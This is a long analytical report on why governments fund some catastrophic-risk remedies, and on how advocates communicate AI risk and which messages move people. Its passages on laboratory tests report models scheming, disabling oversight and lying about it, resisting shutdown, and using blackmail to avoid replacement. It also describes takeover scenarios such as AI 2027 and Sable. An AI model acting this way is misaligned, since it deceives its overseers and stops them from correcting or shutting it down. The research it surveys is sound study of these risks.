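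The United States later built a smaller system, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. The interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests, which the military planned in advance. Suppose that each has a 55% chance of success, that failures are independent, and that the defenders fire four at every warhead. The chance of stopping one warhead is then about 96%:

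1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.96

The chance of stopping all ten warheads is only about 66%, and the attempt would use 40 of the system's 44 interceptors. Russia has more than a thousand warheads. Failures are also unlikely to be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool the next three.

Interceptors in low orbit move constantly around the Earth, so when an enemy launches a missile, most are too far away to stop it. In 2003 an American Physical Society study group estimated that a defence against even a single missile could need a thousand or more interceptors in orbit.

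President Donald Trump revived the idea of a national missile shield in January 2025. His Golden Dome is named after Israel's Iron Dome, which mostly stops short-range rockets, a far easier task than stopping intercontinental missiles. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion, take about three years and be close to 100% effective. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system designed to stop only one or two North Korean missiles. Congress nevertheless provided about $24 billion for missile defence in one law that July, roughly 160 times NASA's 2022 budget for planetary defence.

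Missile defence does badly on Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions, mainly because it faces an opponent who, unlike an asteroid, can release decoys or change a missile's course to avoid interception. Nobody can be sure how well the defence works without a war. Remedies for loss of control of AI could have a similar weakness if models behave well only during tests.

Supporters reply that even an imperfect shield could save a city and make an attacker less confident. That may be true of a small attack. But the shield has also attracted money for political reasons. It creates contracts and jobs in many congressional districts, spreads the cost across all taxpayers, and doesn't require any American industry to stop what it is doing.

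### Which explanation fits best?

The table adds flood preparedness and climate change to the three main cases. The entries are rough, and the costs cover different periods.

| Case | Concreteness | Cost to the United States | Organised interests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Vivid harm, tested device | About $150 million a year | Almost no opposition | Reliable but modest funding |
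| Ozone layer | Fairly vivid harm, simple mechanism, plausible substitutes | $21 billion | Producers objected, then accepted limits | A binding treaty |
| Missile defence | Vivid harm, vivid but unproven device | Tens or hundreds of billions | Contractors in favour, many scientists against | Very large funding |
| Floods | Vivid harm, familiar devices | Less than the damage it prevents | Little on either side | Too little preparedness |
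| Climate change (Kyoto) | Partly vivid harm, many partial remedies | $325 billion | Strong opposition from energy companies | The United States never ratified |

Concreteness explains surprisingly little about which projects governments have funded. Floods are at least as concrete as any of the other dangers, since people have lived through them and engineers have built levees for centuries, but the US federal government neglected to prepare for them for decades. Cost is a better explanation. It helps explain why the United States joined the ozone treaty and rejected the climate treaty, but not why it funded missile defence, which is enormously expensive and may not work.

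The influence of organised interests is the explanation that best fits these cases. Missile defence has powerful supporters and gets a great deal of money. The ozone treaty became much easier to achieve once American CFC producers stopped fighting it, while energy companies kept fighting limits on carbon. Asteroid defence and flood protection have few opponents but also few rich supporters, and both get far less money than missile defence.

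A dull danger can also get plenty of money. In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend roughly $100 billion fixing this "millennium bug". The problem was easy to explain, programmers knew how to correct it, and nobody could move the deadline. Most importantly, companies and agencies were protecting their own systems, so they didn't have to wait for anyone else to pay.

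Half a dozen cases are too few to distinguish between this many explanations, particularly when the interests involved also affect the cost estimates and the publicity. Concreteness probably still affects which remedy a government chooses. A politician worried about nuclear war can more easily persuade voters to support a missile shield than an arms-control treaty, even if the treaty would do more.

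If organised interests matter this much, advocates of AI safety should find it easier to get money for research and testing tools than to get rules that slow AI companies down, however clearly they describe the danger. Companies and universities can gain from research. Strict rules would cost some of the richest companies in the world a great deal, and those companies have no obvious substitute to sell.

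## How have advocates tried to make the danger from AI concrete?

AI safety advocates can change how they describe the danger, though not how much money AI companies have at stake. Over more than twenty years, they have tried thought experiments, research problems, films, signed statements, dated scenarios and live demonstrations. Each made a different part of the argument easier to follow, usually for a different audience.

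### Paperclips and brooms

The best-known thought experiment comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence, an AI that vastly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, because its programmers had made a mistake when they designed its goals.

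Bostrom argued that even such an intelligent machine wouldn't correct the mistake, because it would judge every option by its current goal. If it changed that goal, it would make fewer paperclips, so it would resist the change. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly.

The story showed philosophers, and later a much wider public, that an AI could be extremely dangerous without hating anyone. It did much less to show how the danger would arise, because it begins with a superintelligence that already exists. It also didn't suggest a particular policy. Bostrom thought at the time that the safest course was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could protect people from other dangerous technologies.

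Eliezer Yudkowsky later used a more familiar picture. At a 2016 conference, he suggested that an AI out of control would look less like the Terminator than like the broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life in a Disney film (Conn, 2016, *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*). Mickey orders the broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it, so it floods the room. The broom is a better analogy than a killer robot because it is obedient and has no malice, but a cartoon about magic can't show how a real computer program would come to behave that way.

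### A robot that hides the mess

Machine-learning researchers wanted something they could test. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five ways an ordinary AI system could cause an accident, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They avoided superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios could lead to speculative and imprecise discussions.

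| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone like a sweet wrapper, because people can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

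These problems are harder than they look. To protect the vase, a designer could penalise the robot for changing the room:

score = reward for cleaning − penalty for the difference between the room now and the room at the start

However, the robot would then also try to stop anyone else from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That works better, but doing nothing can also cause harm. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box might drop it.

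Researchers could also turn these problems into experiments. In one test environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an AI has to reach a goal in a simple puzzle with a box. The reward depends only on reaching the goal. A separate performance score subtracts 5 points if the AI leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, where nobody can get it out. The gap between the two scores measures damage that the designer cared about but forgot to include in the reward.

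The example of a robot breaking a vase made the mechanism visible to the people best placed to work on it. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues expected such problems to matter more as AI systems gained autonomy. But the example made the cause concrete by making the harm small, too small for anyone to lobby a senator about.

The film *Slaughterbots* (2017) did the opposite. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and they showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the film, unknown attackers send swarms of palm-sized drones against politicians and students, and the drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them with small explosive charges. The harm was vivid, the drones were built from fairly familiar parts, and a treaty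 was an obvious remedy.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected that the film assumed governments would mass-produce such weapons and nobody would develop good defences. Russell and several colleagues disputed this. By the end of 2025, governments still hadn't agreed on a treaty, perhaps because some of those that would have to sign it were developing autonomous weapons. The film was also about misuse, with drones that do exactly what their owners want, so it couldn't illustrate loss of control.

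### From one sentence to a whole story

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement in 2023. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't explain how AI could kill everyone or what governments should do. This made it easier to sign, since people who disagreed about those questions could still agree with the sentence. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

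The statement's concrete element was therefore the list of names, which attracted a lot of press coverage but seems to have done less to interest the public in policy. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news reports in August 2025 about suicides linked to AI. Searches are a crude measure, because people can worry about AI without typing those words.

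*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes in great detail how the danger from AI could arise. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI before leaving, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. Their team thought claims about the future were often "frustratingly vague", so they wrote a story with specific dates, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

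In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI systems to help with its own research. By early 2026, the company is making progress on algorithms 50 percent faster than it would without them. China steals one of the models in 2027. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Eventually, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model is sabotaging work meant to keep it under control. An employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

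The story then has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, AI systems gradually take over government and industry, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design and humanity survives, although the authors thought this ending needed a lot of luck.

AI 2027 makes the mechanism about as visible as it can be for something that hasn't happened. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read to the end. The response to AI 2027 was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Trippenbach and colleagues are less impressed, because they think most readers underestimate compound growth and will find the second half unrealistic.

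Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Most of the book is a general argument, but the middle tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control and eventually causes human extinction. They don't claim that events would follow this path. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can be confident you'll lose without knowing which moves will beat you.

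The chess comparison is a good reply to someone who says that extinction is unlikely because nobody can describe exactly how it would happen. But in chess, we know that the program is stronger and is trying to win. The comparison assumes that future AI systems will also have aims opposed to ours, which sceptics doubt.

Trippenbach and colleagues worry that a message as stark as the book's title makes people defensive, because people don't like to think about their own deaths. Their argument relies on terror management theory, but Many Labs 4, a project involving about 20 laboratories, failed to reproduce one of the theory's well-known findings. The title could still put people off, but the theory isn't strong evidence that it does.

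### Showing the behaviour in a laboratory

A story can't prove that a real AI system would deceive anyone, but from 2024 onward, researchers published tests in which existing models did things that closely resembled the early events in these stories.

In December 2024, the nonprofit Apollo Research reported that several leading models sometimes schemed when their instructions conflicted with what their developers seemed to want. Some tried to disable what they took to be oversight, and some denied it when questioned. In 2025, another nonprofit, Palisade Research, found that OpenAI's model o3 interfered with an attempt to shut it down in 7 out of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional workplace and found that many would use blackmail to avoid being replaced.

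Critics replied that the settings were contrived. The researchers had invented the workplace, put a conflict in it, and left the model few good options. A model trained on a lot of fiction might just be continuing the story it seemed to be in. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They thought both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked proper comparison groups, and were too quick to describe behaviour in human terms.

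Researchers at Google DeepMind raised a more specific problem with the shutdown tests. The models had instructions both to finish a task and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which mattered more. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models and found that resistance often fell but did not always go away.

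The people who run these tests mostly accept that the settings are artificial. Anthropic noted that it had deliberately limited the models' options and knew of no such blackmail in real use. Their reply is that a safety test should look for rare failures before they happen by themselves, as a crash test does. Rare failures also matter more when a system is used on a huge scale. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in a million puts a model in a similar conflict, that it misbehaves in 7% of those cases, and that people give it a billion tasks a day:

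1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.07 = 70 incidents a day

Anthropic also had some evidence that models were not just playing along with a fictional scenario. Its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. You'd expect the reverse if the model behaved badly because it had recognised the scenario as fiction. However, this is a correlation, and what a model writes about its beliefs may not drive its behaviour.

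These tests are good evidence that training does not reliably prevent such behaviour, but weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use or whether models have lasting aims of their own. That limitation mattered a great deal until 2026, when advocates could also point to a real incident involving the company Hugging Face. Legislators who see a two-minute video of a test probably won't learn how many attempts it took to produce the result.

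### Taking the case to legislators

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has used all of this material in private briefings for British politicians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI adviser Leticia García Martínez recommends against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because a politician will ask how and has little reason to trust a stranger's answer. She instead shows politicians the 2023 statement and its signatories, then explains how developers train AI and gives examples such as Apollo's tests.

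Some politicians had never seen AI do anything impressive. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Another common obstacle was the belief that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. Many were surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed models to deceive people or resist shutdown.

Staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed one, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. That was an achievement, although signing was easier because the statement reports that scientists and chief executives consider extinction a risk, so politicians didn't have to make that claim themselves. They did have to endorse binding regulation and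 agree that superintelligence would compromise national security.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Both work with ControlAI and declare a conflict of interest. By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians who had a meeting and weren't already supporters, just under half signed afterwards. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject, so this rate may not hold for politicians in general.

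Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026, a group of MPs also proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's work in Canada also led to parliamentary hearings, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*.

In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government declined, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Two weeks later, American lawmakers unveiled their own bill for a permanent ban, which Barrett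 (2026) described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Out-Law thought the American bill was unlikely to get far in a Republican Congress.

The letter to Burnham had also asked him to seek an international agreement when Britain led the G20 in 2027. On 30 November he said he would seek one on human control of AI, in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The briefings may have contributed, but so much else happened in 2026 that it is hard to say how much they did.

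Of the four outcomes, ControlAI has clearly gained stated support and some parliamentary effort, but no law. One reason may be that the industry meets ministers far more often. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, but ministers have far more control over which bills pass.

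CivAI, a Californian nonprofit founded by two software engineers, makes the danger personal by showing officials how easily AI can clone their voices, fake compromising pictures of them or write a convincing scam email. "It hits qualitatively differently when you see it for yourself," co-founder Lucas Hansen said in the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo*. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California State Assembly, let CivAI imitate him and called the result "a wake-up call for policymakers", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

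By May 2025, 25 states had laws on election deepfakes and more than half had laws on intimate ones. CivAI doesn't deserve credit for these laws, because many came before its demonstrations, deepfakes already had real victims, and its founders weren't pitching particular policies to lawmakers at the time. The demonstrations, such as cloning a legislator's voice, also mostly concern fraud and disinformation, so they teach legislators a lot about misuse but very little about loss of control.

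Palisade comes closer to that subject, since it shows policymakers how AI systems can hack as well as how they respond to shutdown. It is hard to identify a law that resulted from its work either. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of giving a demonstration to a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators and comparing how the two halves vote.

### The price of detail

Every detail that makes a scenario easier to picture also makes it less likely to come true, but readers tend to find it more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. *AI 2027* had to specify a particular set of goals for its fictional AI, and Lifland, a co-author, recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. His co-author Kokotajlo called the chance of the exact scenario "extremely small" in an interview with Jasmine Sun (*forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*), though he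 expected broad similarities between the story and real events.

An outcome can be likely even if every route to it is unlikely, because the probabilities of separate routes add up:

P(loss of control) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + P(route 3) + …

Fifty routes with a probability of 0.5% each would make the outcome 25% likely. This is a sound reply to anyone who rejects the conclusion because one detail is far-fetched, but not to someone who doubts a step that all the routes share. If every route requires AI to develop stable aims of its own, and a sceptic gives that a 5% chance, the total can't be more than 5%, however many routes there are.

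Leaving out everything improbable would not make a scenario realistic either. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. In any given month, the best guess is that nothing extraordinary happens. But over three years, there is a 67% chance of at least one such event:

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

A story in which every step is the most likely one would be too dull. Lifland thought *AI 2027* may have needed more strange events, but recognised that each one would give critics more to attack.

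Kokotajlo also thinks that writing in detail reveals things that people would miss in an abstract argument. One of the team's war games produced a scenario he hadn't considered before. Players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, which let leaders check whether a rival was keeping to a treaty. Leaders could also test their own officials for loyalty, which led to a coup.

His answer to false certainty is to have many scenarios, so that readers see a tree of possible futures. This hasn't gone very well. The team offered prizes for alternatives and received about 15 entries, mostly poor ones. It has since written a long scenario itself, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, but that is a recommendation rather than another forecast. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures side by side, which conveys uncertainty much better, though the vice president seems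 less likely to discuss all five in an interview.

Most of the trouble came from the title. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to overtake humans, but each thought it would probably take longer. Many readers took the date as a firm prediction. After Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from 2028 to about 2030, the *Guardian* reported in a January 2026 headline that he had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Anyone who had dismissed the argument because the date slipped would have had to reconsider within a year.

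Being specific also attracted useful criticism. A blogger called titotal found faults in the model behind the dates, and the team corrected some of them. The 2023 statement contains nothing precise enough to check in this way.

### Is it just science fiction?

Some critics object to the format itself. According to Sun, Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argue that *AI 2027* uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable and obscures people's power to prevent it. The computer scientist Ben Recht thought such forecasts mix evidence with advocacy. Others call *AI 2027* science fiction.

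Kokotajlo answers that novelists write to entertain or to make a point, while his team tried to predict what would happen. That difference is real, but trying to predict the future doesn't make a forecast accurate, and his record is better evidence. In a 2021 scenario, published more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also got things wrong, and we probably wouldn't have heard of him if the scenario had failed, so this one success is only modest evidence.

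Another objection is that AI systems might learn to misbehave from stories about misbehaving AI. Kokotajlo compared this to finding raccoons living in the machinery of a Moon rocket. In his analogy, the raccoons should be removed, but nobody should board a rocket built by people who let them in.

People can be reluctant to discuss a forecast that resembles a film, although the resemblance is not evidence against it. The campaign group PauseAI, in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, recalls that people laughed when existential risk first came up at a White House briefing, and thinks politicians and scientists keep quiet because they fear the same reaction. PauseAI also worries that films have taught audiences to expect a hero who outwits the machine. The race ending of *AI 2027* has no such hero, which may be one reason it feels less like a film to people who finish it than to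 people who have only heard the summary.

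## Which messages about AI risk move people in tests?

Advocates mostly chose their thought experiments, films and scenarios without first testing them on the public. Trippenbach and colleagues did run a test. In November 2025 they advised other advocates who want the public to press for AI regulation to talk about jobs and children, arguing that talk of extinction doesn't mobilise people.

The team that ran the message test was not neutral. Its members came from the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. An earlier survey had persuaded them that jobs and relationships were the best themes, and they presented the message test as confirmation. But campaigners have a good reason to find out which messages work, and these campaigners also worry about extinction, so they can't have entirely welcomed the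 result.

### Picking the best and worst of four

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to learn which messages would make people likeliest to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. On average, each person saw each message about three times:

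15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3

Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. Its main advantage is that people can't say they like everything. If people rate messages one at a time, many give almost all of them high marks, which makes it hard to tell which is best.

Messages about jobs were the most compelling, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People picked messages about inequality and mental health as the least compelling more often than as the most compelling. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. The three messages about children did about equally well, so that theme's success probably didn't depend on the wording of any one message.

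With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can greatly lower a theme's average score. One of the mental health messages was a small personal story, the kind campaigners often expect to work best. In it, the speaker recalls that AI "was a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real. People disliked this message so much that it pulled down the theme's average, which was zero without it.

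The ranking only partly fits the paper's conclusion that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate. Inequality and mental health problems are immediate harms, yet both ranked below weapons of mass destruction, which hardly anyone has encountered.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking compares messages with each other, so it can't show whether any of them makes people act. In a made-up example, 100 people each pick the most and least compelling of four messages. A message's score is the share who picked it as most compelling minus the share who picked it as least compelling. In a separate experiment, a new group of 100 people reads each message, and researchers count how many write to their representative.

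| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score | Letters written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 | 2 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +0.20 | 2 |
| Weapons | 10 | 30 | −0.20 | 1 |
| Extinction | 15 | 50 | −0.35 | 5 |

The scores always add up to zero, so some message has to do badly even if all four are excellent. They would be the same whether nobody wrote a letter or everybody did. The message with the worst score could still produce the most letters if most people dislike it but a few take it very seriously, and a campaign often depends on those few. The jobs message might well win on both measures, but we can't determine that from the ranking.

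People also seem to answer differently when they don't have to choose between worries. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own five-country survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, so by that measure the three worries are about equally common.

The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat from AI to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

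The paper recommends concentrating on two groups that are unusually likely to take civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older and richer, and worry more about society as a whole. Both groups came from the five-country survey, but the message test reported its results by characteristics such as age, sex and vote. The best message for these groups could therefore differ from the best message for the average American.

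### Three explanations for the last place

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why existential risk fails to engage people. They acknowledge that they are extending findings from other topics and that nobody has tested these explanations directly on AI.

One relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and people protect themselves from this anxiety by clinging to their culture's values. In the standard experiment, some people write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as toothache. Everyone then reads an essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that the people who wrote about death will prefer the patriotic essay more strongly.

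Several hundred experiments seemed to support the theory, and a 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.82, which is large. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, registered their plans in advance and tested the theory on 101 Norwegian students and then on 784 Americans. Neither experiment found the effect. If the true effect were anywhere near 0.82, the larger experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

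Many Labs 4 was even larger, with more than 2,000 participants, and also failed to find the effect. It estimated the effect at 0.07, with a plausible range from −0.03 to 0.17. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the data in many ways, and most of the analyses counted against the theory. In Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, the project's organisers accepted that the effect might appear only in certain political climates or after events such as a terrorist attack. They also thought that confidence in the theory now required a convincing new demonstration.

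*Registered Replication Report*, which covers 3,447 people in 22 laboratories, confirmed one part of the theory, that reminders of death make death-related thoughts come to mind more easily. It is doubtful whether those thoughts then make people defend their values more strongly.

Even if that step were sound, a preference for a patriotic essay would be weak evidence of whether someone rejects a warning. Research on fear appeals is more relevant, since warnings about smoking and HIV are also about death. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no audience for which such warnings backfired on average. Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence also fits this argument poorly, because the news stories about suicides linked to AI drew far more searches than AI extinction, and those stories are about death too, although somebody else's.

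Another explanation is that people underestimate compound growth. That may affect how people respond to a long scenario such as *AI 2027*, but it is less likely to explain why they dislike a message of about a dozen words, since they hardly need to estimate a growth rate to understand it.

The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they connect it with themselves, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one. The effect on memory is well supported, but people can remember a message without acting on it.

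### The Day After

The 1983 film *The Day After*, in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City, is a problem for all of these explanations. It was full of death, yet Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it influenced both policy and public opinion. They answer that memories of the Second World War had made the subject familiar.

That answer would fit a German film better than *The Day After*, which was made for American television and drew about 100 million American viewers. World War II had left mainland American cities almost untouched. More than half of the viewers had been born after it ended, and most knew Hiroshima from photographs.

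So photographs of a real event may be enough, even without any personal memory. AI risk had no such photographs when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote. The film also set its war among farms, hospitals and university buildings in and around an ordinary Kansas town. Apparently, a danger without precedent can seem close if it is shown somewhere familiar.

The film's effect is easy to exaggerate. It reached a public that was already mobilised, since hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York against nuclear weapons the year before. President Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed", and four years later he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, but a great deal else had happened by then, including a change of leader in Moscow.

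### Vivid stories and frightening ones

Other researchers have tested AI messages against a comparison group or another version of the same message, which is a better way to tell whether a message has an effect.

Tabi Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, wrote stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics. 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia reported how concerned they were about AI risks before and after reading one story.

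Every story increased concern, and those about an individual increased it slightly more. The difference was only 0.06 points on the study's scale, and the true value could plausibly be close to zero or about twice as large. Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and those ratings statistically accounted for the difference in concern. The researchers didn't vary vividness separately from the type of victim, so the evidence that vividness caused the difference is correlational.

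The result fits research on charity, in which identifying a victim sometimes makes people feel more without making them give more. An advocate choosing between a story and a statistic might as well use the story, but shouldn't expect it to make much difference.

The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only one about an imaginary future event, since the others came from news reports. This is slight evidence that a harm doesn't need to have happened already to be compelling, although people have certainly heard of nerve agents. None of the stories was about loss of control, so the study can't show whether a story would make that danger more compelling too.

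For an Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger tested messages about AI catastrophe on 1,200 Americans, divided into four groups. Three groups each read a version of an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a disaster through misuse or by getting out of control. One version focused on the danger, another emphasised promising work to prevent it, and a third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read nothing.

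The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% thought the existential risk was extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing, and the share who thought it extremely low fell by about two-thirds. This is evidence against the idea that people simply dismiss messages about human extinction. Some readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

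The articles' effect on support depended on the policy. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest on average among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.23 or more, so it may well have missed a smaller one. For a six-month pause in AI development, the frightening article increased support the most, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive.

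That makes some sense, because if experts are already solving the problem, there is less reason to stop everything and more reason to think a regulator could help. An advocate therefore has to decide what to ask for before choosing a tone.

Roniger acknowledged that she had tested too many things without firm predictions and had used only one article of each kind, so the articles may have differed in ways other than their tone. She also noted that Republicans saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. Making them more afraid of AI may therefore not increase their support for regulation.

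### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some researchers who study bias and misinformation have a different complaint, that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. A comparison group read none.

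Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much the ratings changed.

| Rating of present harms | When first tested | When repeated |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
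| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction, and it did not reappear in the next experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if nothing were going on, testing that many at the usual threshold would produce three or four false alarms:

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

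After they corrected for this, only the first figure in the table was clearly different from zero, and it was in the opposite direction to what distraction would produce.

The finding is about members of the public in the minutes after they read headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the finding does not show whether talk of extinction affects where funders and regulators put their money and attention.

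The experiments also suggest a simpler reason than fear of death for why extinction ranked so low in Trippenbach and colleagues' study. People thought catastrophe was much less likely than present harms but rated their impact about the same. If someone thinks extinction is very unlikely, a message about it will seem less compelling than one about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys showing that the public considers catastrophe unlikely. On this explanation, the ranking would change if people came to think the danger was more likely.

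It is still odd that people rated the impact of a catastrophe no higher than that of biased software. Perhaps they gave a high score to anything that sounded bad and had no room left on the scale for something much worse.

### When reassurance counts as success

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, wanted people to worry less about a machine takeover and more about bias, which is nearly the opposite of the aim of Roniger's frightening article. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on interviews, focus groups and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans in total.

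The institute's researchers recommend defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't conscious in the way humans are. In interviews and focus groups, some people who had thought AI might one day take over seemed reassured by this definition and began to talk about AI as a tool that humans control. The institute counts this change as progress because it leaves people free to think about biased data.

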